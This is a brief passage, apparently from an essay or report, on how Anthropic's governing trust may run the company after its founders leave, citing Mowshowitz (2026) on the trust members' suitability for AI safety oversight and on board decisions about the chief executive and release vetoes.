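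This arrangement will face a harder test when the founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run the company once enough of them have gone, but that its members look better suited to general corporate oversight than to AI safety. Their board will then have to choose a chief executive, set that person's pay and decide who can block a release.
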